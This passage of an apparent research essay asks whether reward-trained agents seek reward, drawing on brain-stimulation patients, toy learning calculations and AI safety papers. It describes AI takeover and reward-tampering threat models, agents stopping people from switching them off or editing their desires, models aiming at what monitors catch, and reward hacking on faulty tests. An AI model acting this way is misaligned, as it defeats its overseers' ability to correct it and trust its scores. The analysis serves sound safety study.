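Subtracting a forecast from both rewards, as most practical methods do, would not change this average. If a press brings more reward than the alternative, the learner tends to press more and more. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance of pressing and α is 0.1.

| Reward from a press | Choices until it presses half the time | Presses among those choices |
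|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 120 | about 6 |
| 2 | about 1,080 | about 56 |
| 1.2 | about 5,400 | about 280 |
| 1 | never, on average | none needed, as pressing has no advantage |

These figures are based on the average change, and a single run would depend a good deal on luck. When R is 10, the learner spends nearly half of the 120 choices getting from 1% to 2%, because it rarely presses at first and so has little to learn from. Once it reaches 50%, it needs another 120 choices to reach 99%.

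If p, the probability of pressing, is exactly 0, the learner never changes, however large the reward for pressing would be. The office worker is in this position because she has no button to press. A patient is no longer in it once a physician hands him the button and he tries it.

This learner is an extreme case of an agent that was shaped by reward but does not have reward as its goal. Turner's essay covers this kind of learner, because its simple learning rule, REINFORCE, is a model-free policy gradient method. When the reward is 10, the learner becomes a heavy user after only about six presses, and anyone who judged it by its number of presses would think it was obsessed with reward.

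The learner comes to press much faster when the reward is stronger. If it makes one choice every ten seconds, it reaches pressing 50% of the time in twenty minutes when R is 10 and in fifteen hours when R is 1.2. With the weaker reward, it would still be pressing only about 1.3% of the time at the end of a three-hour session. The learning rate is invented, so these times are not predictions about real patients, but the ratio of 45 between them doesn't depend on that rate.

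If a patient has pressed hundreds of times and still presses sparingly, the most likely explanation therefore concerns R. The current may have been a weak reward, which is quite possible because the match is uncertain at most electrode sites. Otherwise, something must have counteracted the reinforcement. It could have been a wish to protect other goals, as in Turner's argument, but then the patient held back despite the reinforcement.

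Disconnecting the button would distinguish this learner from a reward seeker much better than counting presses. Suppose someone cuts the wire and tells the patient. A reward seeker who understands this stops at once. The simple learner, if its chance of pressing has reached 99%, now gets a reward of 0 from pressing and 1 from anything else, but it tries anything else so rarely that it makes about 1,000 more presses before that chance drops to 50%. Real animals learn faster, and Olds's first rat gave up after about seven presses. Nobody seems to have tried the test on Heath's patients. Bishop, Elder and Heath did rewire their subject's controls, but he may not have known what they did even before the change.

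### Why a reward seeker might press sparingly

A patient who plans ahead and wants only reward would not necessarily press the most, even if that patient optimized for reward more accurately than anyone else. This holds even if, as an answer posted under *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues, more rational and capable people optimize for future reward more strictly and accurately.

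The effect of a press may wear off with frequent use. Suppose a press brings a reward of R = 10(1 − p), where p is the share of recent choices that were presses, and any other choice brings 1. The simple learner, which credits each press only with the reward that immediately follows, presses more and more until a press brings no more than the alternative, at p = 90%. Every choice then brings 1, so the learner is no better off than it would be without the button.

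A planner that seeks reward would maximize its average reward per choice, 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p), by pressing 45% of the time, which yields about 3 per choice. It presses half as often as the simple learner and collects three times as much reward. A doctor who took heavy pressing as the sign of a reward seeker would wrongly pick the simple learner. The example is invented, but these patients could realistically become sated. Most of the human evidence comes from septal electrodes, and Olds found that a rat with a septal electrode became sated.

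Stronger stimulation can also make a patient feel worse. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a book by Heath's biographer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. At 5 volts, he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much" and his anxiety rose to 7, so someone who cared only about feeling good would have stopped at 4 volts.

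The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle to treat depression, told Frank that the worst reaction he had seen to too much current was a tingling, as if the patients had drunk too much coffee. Even this milder effect would be a reason to turn the current down.

Pressing also takes effort and time. One press takes almost none of either, but someone who presses all day gets hungry and tired, and eventually a meal or a night's sleep will bring more reward than the next press. A reward seeker would then stop for the same reason as anyone else.

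A patient who wants to keep the button may also ration it. Suppose moderate use brings 40 units of reward a day, with a 1% daily chance that the doctors take the button away for good. Constant use brings 100 units a day, with a 10% daily chance of losing the button. The moderate user keeps the button for 100 days on average and collects 4,000 units, while the constant user keeps it for about 10 days and collects 1,000. Batteries create a similar incentive. The German patient and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, partly to avoid draining the $5,000 battery too quickly. B-19 had no such reason to hold back in his short supervised sessions.

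### Did anyone hold back for the sake of something else?

The argument would be much stronger if a patient had enjoyed the current, could have had more, and stopped because of something else he cared about. No clear case seems to have been reported. The man with narcolepsy may have used his button moderately, but Delgado doesn't say why. The woman with the thalamic electrode comes closest, but in the case report that Mind Hacks quotes, she asked for limits on her access but never stood by a request for long.

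In the German case, the doctor set the limit. According to Nautilus, the man came back the day after agreeing to 3 volts and asked for a higher setting, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and explained that a person should leave room for natural changes of mood. The man gave in but soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a newspaper about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose compulsions had not yet improved after the operation. At one setting of the device she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked him to leave it there. He switched it off, saying that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy. Her request resembles choosing the pleasure of pizza without the pizza. It does not meet Turner's test, because nobody offered her relief from the compulsions without the happiness.

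The interview study *Becoming more oneself?* describes a man called Adrian, who was willing to try other settings when his treatment strained his marriage. He had lost about 95% of his compulsions and was very happy, but his wife felt that he was no longer the man she had married. He talked to strangers, didn't notice when he was annoying people, and embarrassed her in company. The couple tried other settings, but his compulsions returned immediately. Adrian was at least willing to experiment with something that was making him happy, though he would have been giving up relief from an illness, and he had no button that rewarded him for pressing it.

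People also leave a control alone for ordinary reasons. *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports interviews with patients who each had a remote control for their stimulator. Most had been confused about how or how often to use it. Those with more recent operations tended to avoid it, and a few left it to their wives. Those who used it more tended to need it more, and they got used to it over time. This stimulation treats movement problems and isn't meant to be rewarding, but one of Heath's patients could have pressed rarely for the same reasons. High counts are just as hard to interpret, as Heath recognized in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*.

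De Font Reaulx's theory would explain restraint even in a patient with no competing goal. It treats reward as evidence of how valuable things are, much as light reaching the eye is evidence of how far away they are. Reward from an electrode is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a person who wants what is really valuable has no reason to produce it. This could explain restraint after five hundred presses as well as before the first, provided that the patient knows where the feeling comes from and can discount it. However, most illusions persist even when people know about them, and the woman with the thalamic electrode kept stimulating herself although she knew what the current was doing to her.

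### How much should restraint change our minds?

Suppose 60% of people who do not seek reward would use such a button sparingly. It would be hard to justify a much higher figure, because reinforcement alone will push many of them towards heavy use if the current is a strong reward. Suppose 40% of reward seekers would also use it sparingly, whether because the current is weak, because the effect wears off or because they are afraid of losing the device. These numbers are guesses, but they allow for the reasons on both sides. If we start with even odds and then learn that a patient was restrained, the probability that he does not seek reward becomes

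(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

So his restraint raises the probability that he did not seek reward only from 50% to 60%. Heavy use is equally weak evidence of seeking reward, since on the same numbers B-19's 1,500 presses raise the probability that he sought it from 50% to 60%.

Five restrained patients would be stronger evidence than one, raising the probability from 50% to about 88% if their cases were independent. But if the same surgeon had placed all five electrodes at a weakly rewarding site, they would be little better evidence than one patient. The clinical record also doesn't contain five well-documented cases of restraint. If satiation is strong, as in the example of the planner who presses 45% of the time, reward seekers might even be the more restrained group. If we swapped the 60% and the 40% to reflect that, a patient who puts the button down would be slightly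 more likely to be a reward seeker.

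## Would an agent that understands its reward channel take control of it?

Turner's critics argue that an agent clever enough to work out where its reward comes from will see that it can get more by taking over the source than by doing its job. This argument doesn't depend on how often anyone pressed a button. But if they are right, it is hard to explain why a patient who knows what the button does would still leave it alone.

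Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make this argument in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen and Hutter conclude in an article on The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the reasoning in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

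### The number on the box

Cohen imagines a magic box that always correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, by displaying a number between 0 and 1. To get an AI to improve the world, we point a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits and gives the agent the number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a ready-made model of the real world, so it has to learn which actions make the number go up.

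After a while the agent has a long record of actions and rewards. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, two hypotheses fit that record equally well. The reward could be the number on the box (the distal model) or the number that the camera sees, which is nearer to the agent's own computation (the proximal model).

An experiment can distinguish the distal model from the proximal one. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent holds a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera. The agent should receive a reward of 0.4 under the distal model and 0.9 under the proximal one. Once it receives 0.9, improving the world is only an indirect way for it to raise the number the camera sees.

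One of the podcast's hosts asked whether programmers could prevent this by covering the box a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for "doesn't count", such as a button. A slightly longer proximal model would then still fit, in which reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He added that enough such complications might lead the agent to reject the proximal model, and that he would like people to study whether they could.

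Neither the piece of paper nor overwriting the memory cell that stores the reward is a good long-term plan, because people would notice and switch the agent off. An agent that wants the highest possible reward for as long as possible has a reason to stop anybody from interfering, and then to guard against rarer dangers. When a host suggested that sealing off the agent's surroundings would be enough, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. If more resources would cut the risk of losing perfect reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent would use them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that people lose, leaving them none to grow food.

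### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen lists the assumptions behind this conclusion. They concern a sufficiently advanced agent and its circumstances:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and will pay for information that is worth having.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
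4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Some of the actions open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest over that control.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points in each game and test its guesses. He accepts that a system can do some narrow tasks without this reasoning.

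The third assumption is the easiest to contest, and Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer judges my games and I could interfere with it", so the program would never use a move to test the second one. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work, because the proximal model adds little to what it knows.

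Some invented numbers show how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Honest work earns the agent 0.6 per step, and control of the camera would earn it 1. A test takes five steps, during which it earns nothing, so the test costs 3. If q is the probability it gives to the proximal model and M is the number of later steps it cares about, the test is worth running when

0.4 × q × M > 3

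With 10,000 steps ahead, the agent should run the test if it gives the proximal model more than about one chance in 1,300. If it gives that model one chance in a billion, as a chess program might, the expected gain is 0.000004 and it shouldn't bother. If it cares about only five more steps, the test could gain it at most 2, so it shouldn't bother even if it is nearly certain of the proximal model. (The sum makes testing look better than it is, because it treats control as free and certain once the agent knows the answer.)

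Cohen agrees that short-sighted agents are an exception. He can't easily imagine an agent taking over the world to get the next hour's reward. But if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour, a safe horizon would depend on how long breaking it takes. Physical isolation might make the fifth assumption false. He proposes sealing a person and the agent in a room and having the agent care only about reward it gets before the door opens. He has also designed an agent for which the second assumption fails, although he expects ordinary progress to produce agents for which it holds.

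The sixth assumption seems safe when the opponents are human. One host wondered whether other advanced AIs could protect us from the agent. Cohen thinks the agent would offer them maximal reward forever in exchange for staying out of its way, and they would have no reason to refuse. The offer would work only if those AIs also want reward.

The same requirement applies to the first agent. Turner disputes the premise that a reinforcement learner selects its actions to maximize reward. Cohen makes this part of the definition of a reinforcement learner, so it isn't one of the six premises. Turner accepts the conclusion for AIXI, the idealized reward maximizer.

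### Tampering with the function or with its input

The delusion box, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in a 2011 paper, is a precursor to the piece of paper over the camera. It is a device that lets an agent alter what reaches its own senses. A reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides reward tampering into two kinds, tampering with that program or its output and tampering with the information that goes in. The delusion box and the piece of paper are both examples of the second kind.

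Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent has a reason to tamper. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. They draw each decision problem as a diagram, with arrows from the agent's actions to states of the world and from those states to rewards. If no chain of arrows leads from an action through some item to a reward, the agent has no such reason to influence that item. If there is a chain, the agent may have a reason, but the chain doesn't prove it.

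To address tampering with the reward function, they propose having the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, which they call current-RF optimization. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose the reward function gets its information about the goal area from a camera, and the agent has three plans.

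| Plan | Reward the agent would observe | Score by its present function |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the function so that rocks count as +1, then push in three rocks | 3 | −3 |
| Cover the camera with a photograph of ten diamonds | 10 | 10 |

Choosing between the first two plans, an agent that maximizes observed reward rewrites the reward function, while an agent that judges plans by its current reward function pushes in the diamond. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter conclude in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that the second design avoids tampering with the reward function. Both agents understand the rewrite equally well and differ only in how they score the future that follows it. Turner's trash robot leaves its reward button alone for much the same reason, since it judges a future full of button presses by its current concern for trash.

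The present function returns 10 for the photograph, however, because its only input is the camera image. Current-RF optimization alone therefore doesn't answer Cohen, whose agent also tampers with an input. Everitt and colleagues have a separate design principle for inputs, and they argue that the two principles together remove the incentives to tamper with the reward function and its inputs. Bill Hibbard had earlier proposed scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. The photograph would then be worth 0, since the agent's model represents the goal area as empty.

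Everitt and colleagues cite Olds and Milner's rats and the woman with the thalamic electrode as real cases of tampering with a reward function. The woman is a poor example, because they describe the human cases as treatment for mental illness, and her electrode was for pain. And if she was pursuing a sensation, she was tampering with an input rather than the reward function, which is closer to what the agent with the photograph does.

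Neither result shows how a learner will score possible futures if nobody has designed the scoring. Everitt and colleagues use "reinforcement learner" for any agent that optimizes a reward signal, so, like Cohen, they start from an agent that already has reward as its goal.

### Planning with learned desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes planners that rate futures by their learned desires, not by the reward they expect. If people plan this way, their planning is closer to the last column of the table than to the middle one, except that the scoring function keeps changing.

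*Reward Function Design* applies the same reasoning to artificial agents with an actor and a critic. When such an agent makes a complicated plan, it generally uses its learned value estimates, which training has shaped to approximate the true reward. These estimates become less accurate in unfamiliar situations, and inventive plans lead to unfamiliar situations. A plan to take over her own reward channel would be very unfamiliar to someone who has never had a brain electrode.

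Some of a person's learned desires might still be about reward itself, depending on how credit is assigned. The rule that an established predictor keeps the credit makes this less likely. Byrnes adds that credit may go mainly to whatever comes just before a prediction error, and the reward signal arrives slightly too late for that. Credit may also go more readily to simple sensory patterns, such as a taste, than to abstract ideas like "certain signals in my brain", though he isn't sure how this works. Since other things have certainly received some credit, he expects a planner to have only a weak wireheading drive.

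Byrnes disagrees with Cohen more about what the agent will want than about what an agent set on wireheading would do. Like Cohen, he expects such an agent to foresee that people would switch it off and repair it, and to look for a way to stop them.

Like Quintin Pope, Byrnes also thinks an agent might take control of the channel for a reason other than wanting reward. A planner may object to having its desires edited. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his brain slowly changed his favourite ice cream from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if it slowly made him stop loving his children. He expects an artificial planner to sabotage the process that edits its desires as soon as it can, unless it has come to approve of the process, so an agent might seize its reward channel to switch it off.

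In online exchanges in 2025, Byrnes discussed a reward button on a wall, with a wire running behind it. He argued that an agent that has come to want the button pressed won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire, even if it understands the wiring. Doing so would destroy the thing it currently values most and make it stop caring about the button. But if the agent did short the wire once, its value estimates would change and it would want to do it again. In this sense, he agreed that wireheading is an attractor, like an addictive drug.

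The other person in the exchange thought this was too delicate to rely on. They argued that a very simple agent would be content with videos of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and a slightly cleverer one would see that the wire mattered. Byrnes replied that no reward follows the videos, so the agent would learn that they weren't the real thing. He also said that knowing about the wire doesn't change the agent's value estimates until it has tried the wire. That seems right for a learner that updates only on reward it has received, but one that can also update on imagined reward wouldn't need to try the wire first.

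More training might also weaken the protection. If a planner's learned values came to match the reward function perfectly, the planner would value wireheading as highly as the reward function scores it. Byrnes calls this a catch-22, because the values have to move some way towards the reward function for the agent to have useful goals, but its designers don't want them to match it completely.

### Better planners and hidden planners

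Some of Turner's critics think that greater ability closes this gap. Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a cognitive neuroscientist, argues that smarter planners aim at future reward more accurately, and that people aim at it too, but badly. Most people say they would refuse to enter a machine that offered a lifetime of perfect simulated experience. Herd attributes this to poor planning, although it looks like evidence that they care about real things. He thinks they imagine the suffering of the family they would leave behind so vividly that it outweighs all the pleasure they would have. In his view, people judge the future by roughly averaging over the few outcomes that come to mind, and someone who added up the outcomes properly would enter the machine.

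Either choice seems to fit Herd's view, because someone who enters the machine would be maximizing reward, and someone who refuses would also be maximizing it but adding it up badly. The view does predict that people will find the machine more appealing as they think about it more carefully, which researchers could test. In the same discussion, another commenter objected that plenty of very rational people choose what they hold most dear over their own reward when the two directly conflict. Even if clever people were slightly more hedonistic on average, that wouldn't make reward what people aim at.

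Another critic argues that Turner's thesis fails even for the model-free methods to which he limited it, because model-free training can produce a network that learns and plans on its own. Suppose there are two levers, and only the left one usually gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to press the left lever. If training stops and the experimenter then swaps which lever is rewarded, the network keeps pressing left forever. A network with a memory can be trained by the same rule through many swaps, with a record of its recent rewards as input. If the rewards are swapped again after training stops, this network presses the wrong lever a few times, gets nothing, and switches to the other, even though its weights have not changed.

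The second network has in effect learned to calculate the probability that the levers have swapped. Suppose pressing the good lever is rewarded 80% of the time and pressing the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that a swap has just occurred. An unrewarded press is four times as likely after a swap as before one (80% against 20%), so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Four unrewarded presses in a row raise the odds from 1 to 99 to 256 to 99, a probability of about 72%, and the network should then try the other lever.

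This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that an agent can't pursue reward because its training method was model-free. Here the designers make reward one of the policy's inputs, and the policy learns to use it. But the example doesn't show that the network seeks reward in Turner's sense, because a network that sought only the good lever would use the record in the same way. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to give the network a way to forge the record.

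Cohen makes a similar point in reply to Turner. An agent that keeps facing new tasks must treat some observation, such as the score in a video game, as evidence about what it is supposed to achieve. That observation reaches the agent by a physical route that the agent can interfere with. Cohen also finds it hard to believe that anything could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

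Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about words. Turner would say that a program wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that the same program is convinced that reward comes only from winning. Cohen prefers his wording because it shows how strongly the program must be biased towards this belief, the distal model. Byrnes's account explains where such a bias could come from: once a desire predicts reward well, later ideas about the channel get no credit for the reward. Cohen would probably answer that an agent is less capable if it is this closed to a hypothesis that fits all its data. On the podcast Hear This Idea, he says something similar about an agent that has always found a star at the right of the screen and can't adjust when the star moves. But an agent can consider something and still not want it. Byrnes has no interest in cocaine even though he knows what it would do to him,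 so his lack of interest isn't a mistake about the facts.

The hosts also raised Turner's example of evolution, which didn't make people care much about passing on their genes. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can test a trait only by letting real people live with it, so it has had no time to adapt human motives to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could predict the effects of sperm banks and adjust the policy in advance. Similarly, an algorithm that predicted the effects of electrodes could make a learner seek one before it had ever received any current. Human credit assignment, if Byrnes describes it correctly, makes very few such adjustments in advance.

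### Evidence of what?

Cohen's agent treats past rewards as evidence about what will bring more reward. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx thinks people treat reward as evidence of what is valuable, and he reaches the opposite conclusion about wireheading.

The theory in *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts from the fact that reward has two roles in a textbook learning algorithm. It drives the updates, and it is the quantity the agent is supposed to maximize. De Font-Reaulx doubts that one thing can fill both roles in people. If we aimed at the innate signals that food and sex trigger, love and science would only be means to those signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button. If we instead aimed at acquired goals, such as proving a theorem, we would have to explain how we learned them, and learning already requires something to aim at.

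He suggests that the mind aims at a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and uses reward signals to estimate it. Basic value needn't correspond to anything outside the mind, so a man might organize his life around holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines how much basic value each outcome has. The agent never observes θ directly, but it revises its beliefs about θ after each reward.

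Put this agent in front of Cohen's box. It thinks a new policy is equally likely to have made the world worth 0.4 or 0.9. If nothing is covering the box and the camera sees 0.9, the question is settled. If the agent has itself written 0.9 on a piece of paper and covered the box with it, the camera will see 0.9 in either case, so the probability that the world is really worth 0.9 stays at

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

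The paper has given the agent no information, and the agent isn't seeking high readings, so it has no reason to forge one, no matter how well it understands the camera.

Nobody has shown that people work like this, and de Font-Reaulx supports the idea with arguments rather than experiments. His theory also has a difficulty, because it allows for a simpler learner that doesn't reason about θ and feeds each reward signal into the ordinary update. This learner's estimates settle on the right values if the signal is correct on average, but not if it is systematically misleading. In his example, what matters is healthy eating, but the signal responds to sugar. An electrode would mislead such a learner much more, because the update can't take into account that the reward came from a battery. A patient could therefore know that the current was evidence of nothing and still find the button more attractive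 every day.

### What the patients knew

The critics make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that any agent that understands its reward channel will take control of it. The second is that an agent will do so if it understands the channel and also plans to maximize the reward it predicts. These claims are separate, as the two agents that differed over rewriting their reward function show. Both understood what the rewrite would do, but only one had a reason to make it.

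If even one patient had a strongly rewarding current, understood it, had free access to it and still left it alone, that would count against the first claim, because it would show that understanding a reward channel is not enough to make an agent take control of it. Apart from the man in the 1963 experiment, who may not have known what his lever and button did, the patients generally seem to have known that pressing the button sent current into their brains, and they soon knew what it felt like. But no case in the record clearly meets all four conditions.

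The woman with the thalamic electrode may be better evidence here, although she was the heaviest user. She asked people to limit her access, which she would not have done if understanding the channel were enough to make someone want control of it. She did not stick to those requests, and that fits Byrnes's remark about attractors.

If a patient puts the button down, that doesn't count against the second claim, because a defender can say that the patient wasn't planning to maximize reward or was rationing his presses. Heavy use doesn't confirm the claim either, since it can come from habit without any planning.

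The patients were also in a very different position from Cohen's agent. Going through his assumptions in order shows how far their cases could test his prediction.

| Cohen's assumption | Did it hold for the patients? |
|---|---|
| Good hypotheses about the source of reward | Mostly; they could connect the feeling with the button |
| Rational planning | Doubtful, especially under a strong urge |
| No overwhelming bias towards the distal model | Yes; nothing outside the patient had to improve for the feeling to come |
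| Cheap tests | Yes; a single press was enough |
| Lasting control within reach | Hardly; doctors provided and maintained the equipment |
| Able to beat opponents | No; staff could take B-19's unit away despite his protests |

The last two rows matter most. A perfect reward maximizer who was a hospital patient and couldn't keep the device by force would have good reason to stay on good terms with the doctors. A patient's cooperation is therefore no evidence against Cohen's prediction of a takeover, which concerns agents that could succeed at one.

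People's reactions just before the first press would be more informative. Someone who plans to maximize predicted reward should be eager to press the button as soon as she believes the doctor's description of it. Byrnes's planner would be only mildly interested until it had felt the current. The published accounts of Heath's patients mostly describe what happened once the current was on. Even a record of their first reactions would need careful interpretation, because a patient who hesitated might not have believed the doctor.

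## How much do the patients tell us about artificial learners?

Suppose a patient had a strongly rewarding button, understood it, could use it freely and still chose not to. His restraint would be evidence about AI only if whatever held him back also operates in artificial learners. In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people are the best available evidence of how minds come to value things, although they weren't thinking of electrode patients. Since then, researchers have begun to test trained AI systems directly, and their results are better evidence about artificial learners than anything in the clinical record.

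### People as working examples

Turner and Pope use caring about diamonds as an example. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knows how to write a program that cares about real diamonds and not, for instance, about the readings of a diamond sensor. Yet some people do care about diamonds, so some process must have made them care. Turner would rather study that process, which certainly exists, than invent schemes for an idealized agent such as AIXI, for which there may be no neat solution.

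He imagines humans as computers left behind by an alien visitor. The alien's people solved this problem a while ago by building computers out of protein and training them, possibly with deep reinforcement learning and fairly crude reward signals. Some of the computers ended up with our values. The alien has forgotten the details but leaves a few billion of the computers behind, and researchers would surely want to find out how they work.

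Some readers doubted that the findings would carry over to AI. One argued that people treat each other decently partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they treat animals much worse. A defender answered that some people do care about animals, and that we can't tell whether the process behind this care would carry over to AI until we understand it. By analogy, the principles of bird flight also apply to aircraft that can lift a ton, which no bird can do. Another reader objected that AI will lack the evolutionary history that gave people empathy. The reply was that evolution built only the learning process, and that each person's values develop within their lifetime, where researchers can study them.

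To illustrate wireheading, one critic imagined an AI that runs a company and gets its reward from the share price. While it is weak, it raises the price by improving the company, but once it is powerful enough, it takes control of the ticker that reports the price. He compared this to contraception, which gives people the pleasure of sex without the children. Turner answered that the desires for sex and for children probably come from different past reinforcement, so people who use contraception aren't pursuing a reward signal. That seems right about contraception, but we can't infer from it what the AI would have learned to want.

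The most serious objection to using the patients as evidence is practical. A reader compared the evidence from people to the energy in atomic nuclei, which is no use until somebody works out how to extract it. To learn from the patients, we would need to know what they were thinking when the reward arrived, because on Turner's account this determines what the reward strengthens. Heath's equipment only counted their presses. Turner also says he doesn't want to argue that because something works well in people, it will probably work in a slightly smarter AI. But anyone who infers from the patients' restraint that artificial learners will also be restrained is making that argument.

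### What might have held the patients back

Since we don't know the mechanism, we list the circumstances that might have restrained the patients and check whether artificial learners share them. We compare the patients with a language model that developers train by reinforcement learning to do tasks such as programming, using a grader (usually automated) to score its work.

| Circumstance | Patient | Artificial learner | Effect on the artificial learner |
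|---|---|---|---|
| When values form | Mostly before the electrode | Partly in pretraining, partly while the grader is giving rewards | More prone to seek reward |
| Sources of reward | Current competes with food, company and sleep | Often a single score | More prone |
| Satiation | Likely at some sites | None unless the designers add it | More prone |
| Limits on strength and time | Doctors limit the current and often the session | Scores have a maximum and tasks end | Less prone to seek lasting control |
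| Supervision | Staff can take the button away | Monitors may affect the score itself | More prone to study its overseers |
| Access to the channel | A button or a dial | Sometimes the computer that runs the tests | More able to tamper |
| Amount of training | Thousands of presses at most in the recorded sessions | Usually far more graded attempts | More prone, if cheating pays |

The patients grew attached to people and projects before they had a button, so the rewards that shaped those attachments could not also have reinforced pressing. A language model also learns much about human values before reinforcement learning begins, but as Turner came to accept, it learns about rewards and graders during the same period. Its working habits then form while the grader is scoring it. If the grader has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it while still learning to do the job, and so may have no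 firmly established goal that would give it a reason not to.

The number of sources of reward matters because reinforcement depends on the gap between pressing and doing something else. In the earlier calculation, a press brought the simple learner a reward of R and anything else brought 1. If the alternative brings A, the expected change in the log-odds of pressing is

Δz = αp(1 − p)(R − A)

With R at 1.2 and A at 1, the learner needed about 5,400 choices to go from pressing 1% of the time to pressing half the time. With A at 0, it needed only about 900. A patient's alternatives are rarely worth 0, because ordinary activities such as eating are still rewarding. But a model facing a programming task it can't solve may score nothing for honest work and something for cheating.

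Satiation could lead even a patient who wanted only reward to press less than half the time. Scores don't satiate a program, so the hundredth perfect score counts as much as the first. But many tasks are pass or fail, and a model that has passed honestly gains nothing more by tampering. The incentive to tamper is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't do.

Time limits help because an agent that cares only about its score on the present task has little reason to plan a takeover of its reward channel, as Cohen accepts for short-sighted agents. But the model keeps what it has learned after each task ends, so a habit of cheating can still build up over thousands of short tasks.

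Heath's staff could take B-19's stimulation unit away, but the current it delivered didn't depend on what they thought of him. By contrast, when developers penalize a model for whatever their monitors catch, its reward depends partly on what the monitors detect. The model can then score well either by behaving well or by predicting what the monitors will catch, and the developers can't tell which it is doing from the score alone.

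The woman with the thalamic electrode tampered with her device to get a stronger current, which is about the most any patient could do. An agent that writes and runs programs may be working on the same computer as the tests that grade it. It may also get far more practice. B-19's three recorded sessions add up to 3,600 presses, fewer than the 5,400 choices the simple learner needed when pressing had only a small advantage. A long training run could easily include more than 5,400 choices.

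These circumstances aren't equally important, and nobody has measured most of their effects. Still, nearly all of them make an artificial learner more likely than a patient to seek reward. So even if the clinical record contained a clear case of a patient showing restraint, that case would offer little reassurance about AI.

### Exploiting a faulty test

A model that cheats on a test may have picked up a habit of cheating, or it may have learned what the grader checks and aimed at that. It may even seek the high score for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always skips difficult tests without reasoning about reward. They also point out that a model can aim at whatever the grader rewards and still behave well, if the grader rewards good behaviour.

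Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, made a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. They used short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the only way to pass every test was to make an exception for the wrong one. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if that meant making exceptions, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They removed the cheating answers and trained the model on the remaining 146 honest ones, leaving out the instruction to pass the tests.

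On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before the training. When the experimenters left the instruction in place during training, it cheated less. Half of the written reasoning that came with the honest answers mentioned the test cases, and 32% included an intention to pass them. The training probably strengthened this reasoning along with the honest answers, which would explain the increase in cheating. Much the same thing happened to the office worker who thought about her reward signal on the way to the pizza shop.

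Turner, who mentored the project, counts the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations leading up to it. Some commenters thought he was claiming too much. One pointed out that training on written reasoning will naturally make a model write more reasoning of that kind, which doesn't show that training strengthens the hidden computations that produced the answer. Another said that researchers were already worried before 2022 about models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Azarbal agreed that training on the answers alone, without the reasoning, would be a valuable check.

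The same honest answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in two models that already cheated a lot, although ordinary training reduced it further. Azarbal and colleagues don't think this is why commercial models cheat. They also trained their model to imitate selected answers, which is simpler than full reinforcement learning. They show that a model can acquire a habit of exploiting faulty tests without being rewarded for it, but not that the model wants reward.

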